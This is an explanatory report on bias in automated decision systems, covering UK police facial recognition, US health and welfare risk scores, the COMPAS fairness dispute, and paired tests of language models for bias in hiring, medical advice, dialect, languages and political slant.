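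Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The National Physical Laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published it that December. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had heard of the problem only the week before, and called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

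The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) stated that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The ministry and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. However, the *Summary* gives a success rate of over 99% at the police's operational setting, and the laboratory measured rates of 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. This suggests that the police's threshold was about 0.80 or lower, where the large differences between groups appear.

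The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every potential match, and that police treat the results as intelligence and never as evidence. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its report neither supports nor undermines that defence. Police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

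In November 2026, the inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know that a result was not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Earlier that month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) had promised a law on police use of face recognition and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

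### Why rates in the street can differ

The laboratory's photographs were better than many that police have. Every face was in focus and fully in the frame, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police often work with frames from security cameras or doorbells, and Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors found some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Bad images tend to lower the scores of correct matches, so a threshold that works well in the laboratory may miss many more people in practice. POST reports that the error rate of live systems has risen "by up to 9.3%" outside testing. The briefing doesn't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. An error rate of 1% could rise to 10.3% under the first reading, but only to 1.09% under the second.

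A larger database raises the false positive rate. Police search about 19 million custody pictures, roughly 100 times as many as in the test. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that larger databases tend to produce higher scores because they contain more people who look alike. The mix of people in the database also matters. If the custody pictures have the same demographic mix as the arrest figures, the police database has about 190,000 pictures of Black women and 13 million of white men, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. False positive rates would probably be higher for both groups in real use than in the test, and the ratio between them could be smaller.

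Operators' choices also matter, including the threshold, the length of the candidate list and whose pictures go into the database. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) therefore asks police forces to test routinely for bias from the make-up of a watchlist as well as from the software.

Even a correct error rate would not be enough to calculate how many false leads police receive, because nobody has published how many searches are for people who are not in the database. Forces run about 25,000 searches of it a month. If half were for people not in it, the overall rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 would give about 340 searches a month with a false lead. If a tenth were, it would give about 70.

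Error figures look much better for live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police's cameras raised 2,077 alerts, of which POST reports that 2,067 were correct. The ten false alerts were 0.5% of all alerts. The police divide them by all the faces scanned, which gives 0.0003%. Ten false alerts are too few for a useful comparison between ethnic groups. The figures also leave out wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, because nobody knows how many there were.

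### How far better algorithms solve the problem

Test results for the replacement algorithm, made by Idemia, give the strongest support yet to the claim that the best products have almost no bias. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers' photographs. On Idemia's scale, which differs from Cognitec's, the highest score for two different people was 3,051 and the lowest for two pictures of the same person was 3,981. Any threshold between those scores gave no errors for any group.

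This is a large improvement, and it shows that face recognition need not be seriously biased. But the result depends on the gap between the highest score for a wrong match and the lowest score for a right one, and real police work is likely to narrow that gap. A bigger database would contain more lookalikes, which would raise the highest wrong score, and blurred pictures would lower the lowest right score. If the gap closed, police would have to accept some errors again.

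In its test of face recognition software, the National Physical Laboratory lowered the match threshold until 5% of searches for people not in the database returned a match. At that setting, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, but the differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. At a very strict threshold, where the software missed 5% of the people in the database, it missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, a statistically significant difference.

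The Home Office planned to test the new algorithm in operation in early 2026 before bringing it into use. To learn whether the perfect laboratory result holds in operation, it would need the same kind of evidence the laboratory had: pictures typical of police work, a database of realistic size, and the confirmed identity of the person in each picture.

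## Bias in scores that decide who is investigated or treated

Hospitals and welfare offices can't look closely at everyone, so many use a risk score to decide whom to look at first. Developers build the score by training a model on past cases to predict an outcome (the label) from facts about a person. In a face recognition test, the label is the identity of the person in the photograph, which the testers know. Hospitals and welfare offices have no equally certain record of who most needs care or who committed fraud. Developers therefore train on whatever outcome someone recorded, and that choice can create bias.

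### Predicting cost instead of illness

US hospitals and insurers use algorithms to pick patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the largest of these algorithms at an academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later health records, whereas most outside researchers see only a commercial algorithm's results. This access let them find the cause of the bias as well as its size.

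The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The researchers checked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

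The bias came from the label. The developer had trained the algorithm, which did not use race, to predict each patient's health care costs for the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Sick people usually cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, and distrust or discrimination in the clinic. An algorithm that predicts these costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, and an audit of only the cost predictions would find almost nothing wrong.

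To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The well-known 46.5% figure overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance.

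The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training new models on the hospital's data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was a little worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A hospital could defend the cost label if it mainly wanted to save money, but not if it wanted to help the sickest patients.

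The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then trained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, keeping the same kinds of input and the same training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The experiment used existing data, and the manufacturer still had to build the change into its product.

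### Missing answers for people nobody checked

Cost is a poor measure of illness, but hospitals know it for every patient. Welfare offices, by contrast, find out whether a claim was fraudulent only if someone investigates it. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels, because earlier decisions about whom to check determine which cases have a recorded outcome.

Suppose two districts have 1,000 claims each, and 40 claims in each district are fraudulent. Inspectors check 500 claims at random in the first district and 100 in the second, so they find about 20 frauds in the first and 4 in the second. If a developer trains a model on these records and treats every unchecked claim as honest, the model will rate claims from the first district as five times as risky. The office may then send more inspectors there, and next year's records will seem to confirm the score.

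The developer could restrict the training data to claims that somebody checked. That works in this example because the inspectors chose claims at random, but real investigators usually choose claims that look suspicious, so their files overrepresent the kinds of people they already suspect. When Amsterdam trained a welfare model on its past investigations, over half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a similar difficulty. It trained a fraud model on past claims and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*.

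Checking a random sample solves the problem, though it means investigating many honest people. DWP already samples claims to estimate fraud across the benefits system. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that DWP used these checks to estimate that overpayments due to fraud made up 6.8% of spending on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, in 2025–26. But DWP has no equivalent programme for Universal Credit advances, the early payments that its fraud model screens. In a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), Schofield, the department's most senior official, could only say that fraud on advances was between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. That range is too wide to work out what share of the fraud the model misses.

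### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with perfect labels, whether a score is fair depends on the test used. One test is whether groups have the same chance that a flag is correct, and another is whether they have the same chance that a person who has done nothing wrong is flagged. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why a score usually cannot pass both.

The proof uses only the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), the base rate (p) and the positive predictive value (PPV). The base rate is the share of a group that really has the outcome, such as committing another crime. The PPV is the share of flags that are correct.

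In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the score correctly flags pN × (1−FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If 70% of flags are correct, for example, there are 30 wrong flags for every 70 correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

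FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two imaginary groups of 1,000 defendants. In both groups, 70% of the flags are correct and the score misses 30% of the people who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
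| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

A law-abiding member of group A is more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk as a law-abiding member of group B. To lower group A's rate to 13% and still catch 350 reoffenders, the score could wrongly flag only 64 people in that group. About 85% of the flags in group A would then be correct, compared with 70% in group B, so equalizing the rate at which law-abiding people are flagged would make the share of correct flags unequal.

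The conflict disappears if the base rates are the same or if the score flags no one wrongly. Neither is common in predicting crime or fraud. A developer can use the equation to calculate how large a gap the base rates would produce, and anything beyond that needs another explanation.

### The COMPAS dispute

The most famous dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, they found that Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were about half as likely as white people to have a low-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

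Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for Black and white defendants. Flores and colleagues found that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates regardless of race.

Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and found that both sides had measured correctly. Records showed that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended within two years. Because these base rates differed and the flags were equally reliable for both groups, the error rates had to differ. Some critics said that ProPublica's cut-off for "high risk", a score above 4 out of 10, was too low and preferred 7, but a large gap in error rates remained at 7.

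The equation also shows roughly how much of the gap came from the base rates alone. The term p/(1−p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If the score had missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

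Which measure matters more depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone rated high-risk. If the longer sentence adds 12 months, the false positive rates in the table above mean that people in group A who would not have reoffended would serve about two months longer, on average, than their counterparts in group B, even though the flags are equally reliable for both groups. In a care-management programme, a high score brings extra help, so the people most harmed by errors are the sick patients whom the score misses.

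Selective labels weaken both sides' figures, because records of reoffending can include only the offences that the authorities found out about. If police watched Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the difference between 51% and 39% is due to that closer policing, and the flags may not have been equally reliable.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to deal with these problems before it used a model. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find mistakes in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and avoid bias. Its model, Smart Check, scored each application using 15 facts about the applicant, none of which explicitly referred to gender or racial background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

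The most detailed outside audit is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The journalists obtained the code through a public records request and designed tests, but the city ran them on its confidential data, so the journalists had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

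The original model's results depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The pattern resembles the COMPAS results, and for the same reason, which is that the base rates differed between the groups. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled "investigation worthy". These rates reflect the judgement of city staff, not established rule-breaking, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

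The city chose to equalize wrong flags as a share of all applicants, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

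To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the "investigation worthy" cases, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the remaining cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between a non-Western nationality and suspicion. On the same applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. But the difference in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, whom the city had not tried to protect.

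The city then used the corrected model on live applications from June to August 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, the opposite of the original bias. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. The city dropped the project that November. Lighthouse Reports also found that a council of welfare recipients the city had consulted had sharply criticized the plan.

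One likely reason for the extra investigations is that the threshold was too low. The model was trained on files in which over half the cases deserved investigation, so it greatly overestimated how many ordinary applicants did. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. A low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction, and Lighthouse Reports does not offer a firm explanation. Amsterdam's experience is good evidence that removing a bias from old data does not guarantee a fair result for new applicants.

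### The UK's model for benefit advances

DWP still uses its model to score requests for Universal Credit advances, of which the department paid 1.4 million in 2024–25. The model refers the riskiest requests to staff, who approve or refuse the payment. Staff do not see the score or learn that the referral came from the model, and DWP mixes in some randomly chosen requests. These precautions are sensible because people who know that a computer has flagged someone may be too ready to agree.

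An earlier internal analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information law, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In July 2025, the department published a fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred them and how often staff then refused the payment. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral.

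| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

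People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but this estimate is unreliable because the older group made up only 0.1% of the data.

DWP regards a result as good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. The results for couples passed because both ratios were below 1. Yet a referral was only about a quarter as likely to be correct for a couple as for a single claimant, and the model referred couples almost as often. Couples fared badly by the measure that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. DWP's rule does not detect this because it is based on the direction of the ratios and not their size.

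The results for nationality pass Northpointe's test but fail Amsterdam's. Referrals of UK and non-UK nationals were about equally likely to be correct, but the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so their chance of a wrong referral was about 2.3 times as high. The chance of a wrong referral was at least 2.8 times as high for people aged 55 to 65 as for those aged 35 to 44. DWP accepted that the results for nationality and older claimants needed attention and promised to retrain the model. It still concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", partly on the grounds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances and may pose as members of any group.

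The department's better argument is that a wrong referral does little damage. The median delay for referred requests that staff approved was one day, which is far less intrusive than a home visit in Amsterdam. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and people ask for advances because they need money for bills.

DWP also argues that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as random selection. Most referrals could still be wrong if fraud is rare. If 1% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, for example, 97% of referrals would be wrong. Schofield told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, and that DWP's wider controls had prevented much more fraud.

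Campaigners have used these figures to question whether the model is worth its risks. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that DWP did not clarify whether the savings exceeded the cost of the tool. Amnesty International objected that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. The assessment covers only age, one of the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects. DWP asks claimants about others, including race, but the questions are optional, and too few of the people the model flagged had answered them.

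The newest outside review was more favourable. The IMA, which monitors the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry in August 2026 (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). It accepted, partly on the basis of classified material that outsiders cannot check, that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor and that the safeguards work. But leaving nationality out of the inputs is weak evidence of equal treatment, since the American health algorithm left out race and was still biased. Even if the IMA's finding is true, non-UK nationals can still face more than twice as many referrals.

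DWP is meanwhile extending the approach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. DWP could test this model on claims that nobody selected out of suspicion, because it already checks a sample of Universal Credit claims every year for its national fraud estimate, whereas it has no such sample for advances.

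### Are caseworkers any less biased?

The audits partly support a common defence of risk scores, that the people they replace are biased too. In Amsterdam, the old process wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch applicants apparently more often than non-Dutch applicants. The city's first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than its caseworkers. After the reweighting, the model looked substantially fairer than the caseworkers, but only on old applications. During the live pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city had no human results to compare with the model's new biases.

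In the American study, doctors made most of the final decisions about enrolment in the care programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, a difference that may be due to chance. It would have been 26.9% if the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen at each score level. The doctors therefore corrected little of the algorithm's bias, though they did not make it worse. These figures do not show how the doctors would have chosen without the algorithm, because it had already influenced which patients they considered.

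DWP's assessment compares the model with random selection, not with caseworkers' own choices, so it can't show whether the model is fairer than caseworkers. It also treats caseworkers' decisions as the ground truth. If staff were too quick to refuse foreign applicants, some wrong referrals would count as correct, and the model would look fairer to non-UK nationals than it is. Amsterdam's labels have the same weakness. Bias in caseworkers' decisions makes a model trained on them less trustworthy, along with any audit that uses them to assess the model.

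## Bias in the answers of language models

Researchers look for bias in language models' answers mainly with paired tests, in which they give a model two inputs that differ only in a group marker, such as a name, and compare the outputs. They use these tests because many of the questions people ask have no single right answer, and researchers seldom have a record to check the answers against. A welfare office, by comparison, can check a risk score against what its investigators later found.

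### How a paired test works

Economists first used paired tests on human employers. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Employers called back applicants with typically white names 50% more often than those with typically Black names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan ran a similar experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers.

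Researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and told each model to act as a hiring manager, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. The candidate profiles came in pairs with the same education, work history, age and gender. They differed only in the name, which was typically Black in one profile and typically white in the other.

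A single pair shows very little, since a name might matter for one job and not for another. Gao and colleagues therefore tested 24,024 pairs on each model, using a setting that makes a model's answers repeatable. Without it, a model may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers have to ask more than once. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs’ clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues gave each model each version of a case ten times.

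The next step is to compare the outcomes. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, invited only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. In all the other pairs it treated the two alike. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. If names made no difference, the split pairs should fall about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they are from even, where b and c are the two counts:

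χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Luck alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about once in twenty tests, so 186 practically rules it out.

A 5% significance threshold is a weak standard when researchers run many tests. Even if none of the 14 models were biased, there would be about a 51% chance that at least one would appear to be. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.36%. Two of the models that Gao and colleagues tested, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, appeared to favour Black names until the researchers applied this correction.

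A paired test shows that a marker changed the answer, but it can't show which of the two answers was right. It also leaves out the differences that accompany group membership in real life. Two real applicants of different races may have gone to different schools and had different chances of promotion, so a model that rewards expensive universities could favour one group while ignoring names. The American health algorithm that predicted costs did not use race as an input, so it would have passed a paired test on race, yet it underestimated how ill Black patients were. A test that varies names can also pick up more than race, because a first name may suggest someone's age or social class as well, and the model could be reacting to any of these.

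### Hiring

Older hiring software often disadvantaged women and minorities. In a case from 2018, an Amazon model had learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Newer language models mostly favor women and minorities in tests. The table gives some of the gaps that Gao and colleagues measured, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
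|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 towards white names | 1.92 towards men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 towards women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 towards Black names | 2.12 towards women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Of the 13 models released since 2024, seven favoured Black names even after the correction, and none favoured white names. The largest gap was 3.0 points, in a small Llama model. For comparison, Kline, Rose and Walters found a 1.6-point gap in favour of white names among human recruiters at 108 large American companies.

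Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them back towards it. OpenAI's models fit that pattern, as they favoured white names in 2023 and Black names in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. But the explanation is still a guess, because the study includes only one model from 2023 and did not test the training itself.

Averages by race can also hide differences between men and women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a test by An and colleagues with over 360,000 résumés, in which models such as GPT-4o gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. A model can favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the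 same résumé, but recommended lower pay for her, by about 11 cents in the dollar in some models.

The preference for women also appears outside English. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found it in five models that read Japanese-style résumés in Japanese, although Japan's corporate culture has historically favoured men. Removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of the effect.

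The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) examined earlier findings that a simple instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. When the researchers added realistic details to the prompt, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

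*Monocultural Biases* (2026) warns that even a small bias may do more harm if many employers share it. Suppose an applicant has an even chance of rejection at each of ten companies. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in a thousand. If they all use the same model and it treats the applicant the same way each time, the chance is one in two. The paper argues that language models' biases are correlated, so some groups are more likely than others to be rejected by every employer.

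### What *Mobley v. Workday* has established

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 over its AI hiring tool. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he claimed that the tool's algorithm had discriminated against him on all three grounds. The court has not yet decided whether it did.

In 2024, a federal court in California accepted that Workday, a software supplier, could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its product. The next year, it let applicants aged 40 and over pursue their age claims together. The judge called Workday's argument that California's civil rights laws did not apply "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, Sellers (2026) reported in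 *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, judges ask whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it happened. The rulings therefore show that rejected applicants can bring such a case against the maker of the software as well as the employer. Neither the rulings nor the paired tests of language models show that Workday's software treated anyone unfairly, and the tests examined other systems.

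### Medical advice

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues applied the paired test to emergency medicine. The version published in 2025 used 1,000 cases, half of them real and half synthetic, according to TechTarget. The researchers wrote each case in 32 ways, one of which gave no identity, while the others described the same patient as, for example, Black, homeless or rich. Nine models then recommended how urgently to treat the patient, which tests and treatment to give, and whether to assess the patient's mental health. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

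The models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. They also recommended advanced scans more often for rich patients than for others with the same symptoms. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these patterns appeared in all nine models and held after correction for multiple comparisons.

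These differences are harder to judge than a rejected job application. An extra scan may find a tumour, but an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient. Some differences may be reasonable, since homeless people have higher rates of mental illness and a doctor might sensibly ask about it. Giving fewer scans to poorer patients with identical symptoms is much harder to defend. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) explains that Omar and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing the models' answers with doctors' judgements as well as with the models' answers to the version that gave no identity.

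The direction of bias also varies between models and tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models. One of them, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave ethnic minorities out of the teaching cases it wrote for medical students. A hospital therefore can't assume that the results for one model apply to another.

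### Dialect

People also reveal their background through the way they write. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models text in African American English and in standard American English without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard American English.

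When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the newer models gave mostly positive descriptions. Training had apparently taught them to avoid open prejudice but had not removed the association with dialect. A test that changed only names or stated identities could have missed that association.

The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so its figures are out of date, but the problem persisted in later models. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui et al., 2025) found negative associations with dialect speakers in every model tested, and the models' decisions reflected them. Explicitly labelling someone a dialect speaker produced more bias than the dialect itself, the opposite of the American pattern. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race but not about regional origin.

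### Gaps between languages

For speakers of less common languages, the larger problem is often that the system works badly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that even models built on dozens of languages perform well in only a few of the world's more than 7,000, and that the gaps are not narrowing. Over 1,000 languages already have enough speakers, data and digital infrastructure for developers to include them properly. The panel also found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English.

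The panel's best-known examples, dangerous medical mistranslations into Tigrinya, come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used Google Translate, not a chatbot, to translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, another Ethiopian language. Half came from general health information and half from discharge notes at a Boston hospital. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how much harm it could do, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked their judgments.

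The translations failed to convey the meaning adequately in 46.6% of the discharge notes and 38.5% of the general information. Some errors reversed an instruction, such as telling a patient to put weight on a limb that should bear none. Another translation left out the name of the antibiotic the patient had to take. In Amharic, "wean down this medication" became an instruction to cut off breasts.

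These percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. The researchers wanted many kinds of error, so they included sentences that changed a lot when Google Translate translated them into the other language and back. They also selected sentences by their number of medical terms. A clinic would have to sample its own messages to learn how often such errors occur in them.

The main cause is a lack of training text in both languages. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025) reports that most studies of Tigrinya translation used fewer than 20,000 sentence pairs. Nigatu and colleagues tried to work around the shortage in two ways, by rewording the English first and by translating through Arabic. Both methods reduced the number of life-threatening errors, but "antibiotics" still came out as "insecticide" in Tigrinya because the system lacked the right word. Rewording also added mistakes,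 such as describing a patient's "stump" as part of a hand when the original did not name the limb.

Government institutes have begun to work together to test models in different languages. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, participants from several countries gave two openly available models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They found that the strength of safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and that AI graders did not always agree with human ones. This disagreement is a problem for using AI graders to check hundreds of languages at low cost. The exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests, so it does not show how accurate their ordinary answers are.

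### Political slant

A model can also favour a viewpoint. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites evidence that language models reflect the ideology of their creators. It also cites a study across 37 countries in which models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. The panel is right to say only that state control "might" shape models through their training data, because a link across countries doesn't prove the cause.

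In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. These ratings are good evidence of how the answers look to Americans, but a reader in Denmark might place the same answer on public health care in the centre. A true answer can also seem slanted to someone who dislikes it.

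Developers prefer to measure how a model treats opposing requests. Anthropic (2025), in *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, used 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests to argue for each party's health policy, and checked whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by xAI's Grok 4 at 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. One of Anthropic's own models graded the answers, although the company checked some results with other models. The small gaps between the top scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking the companies.

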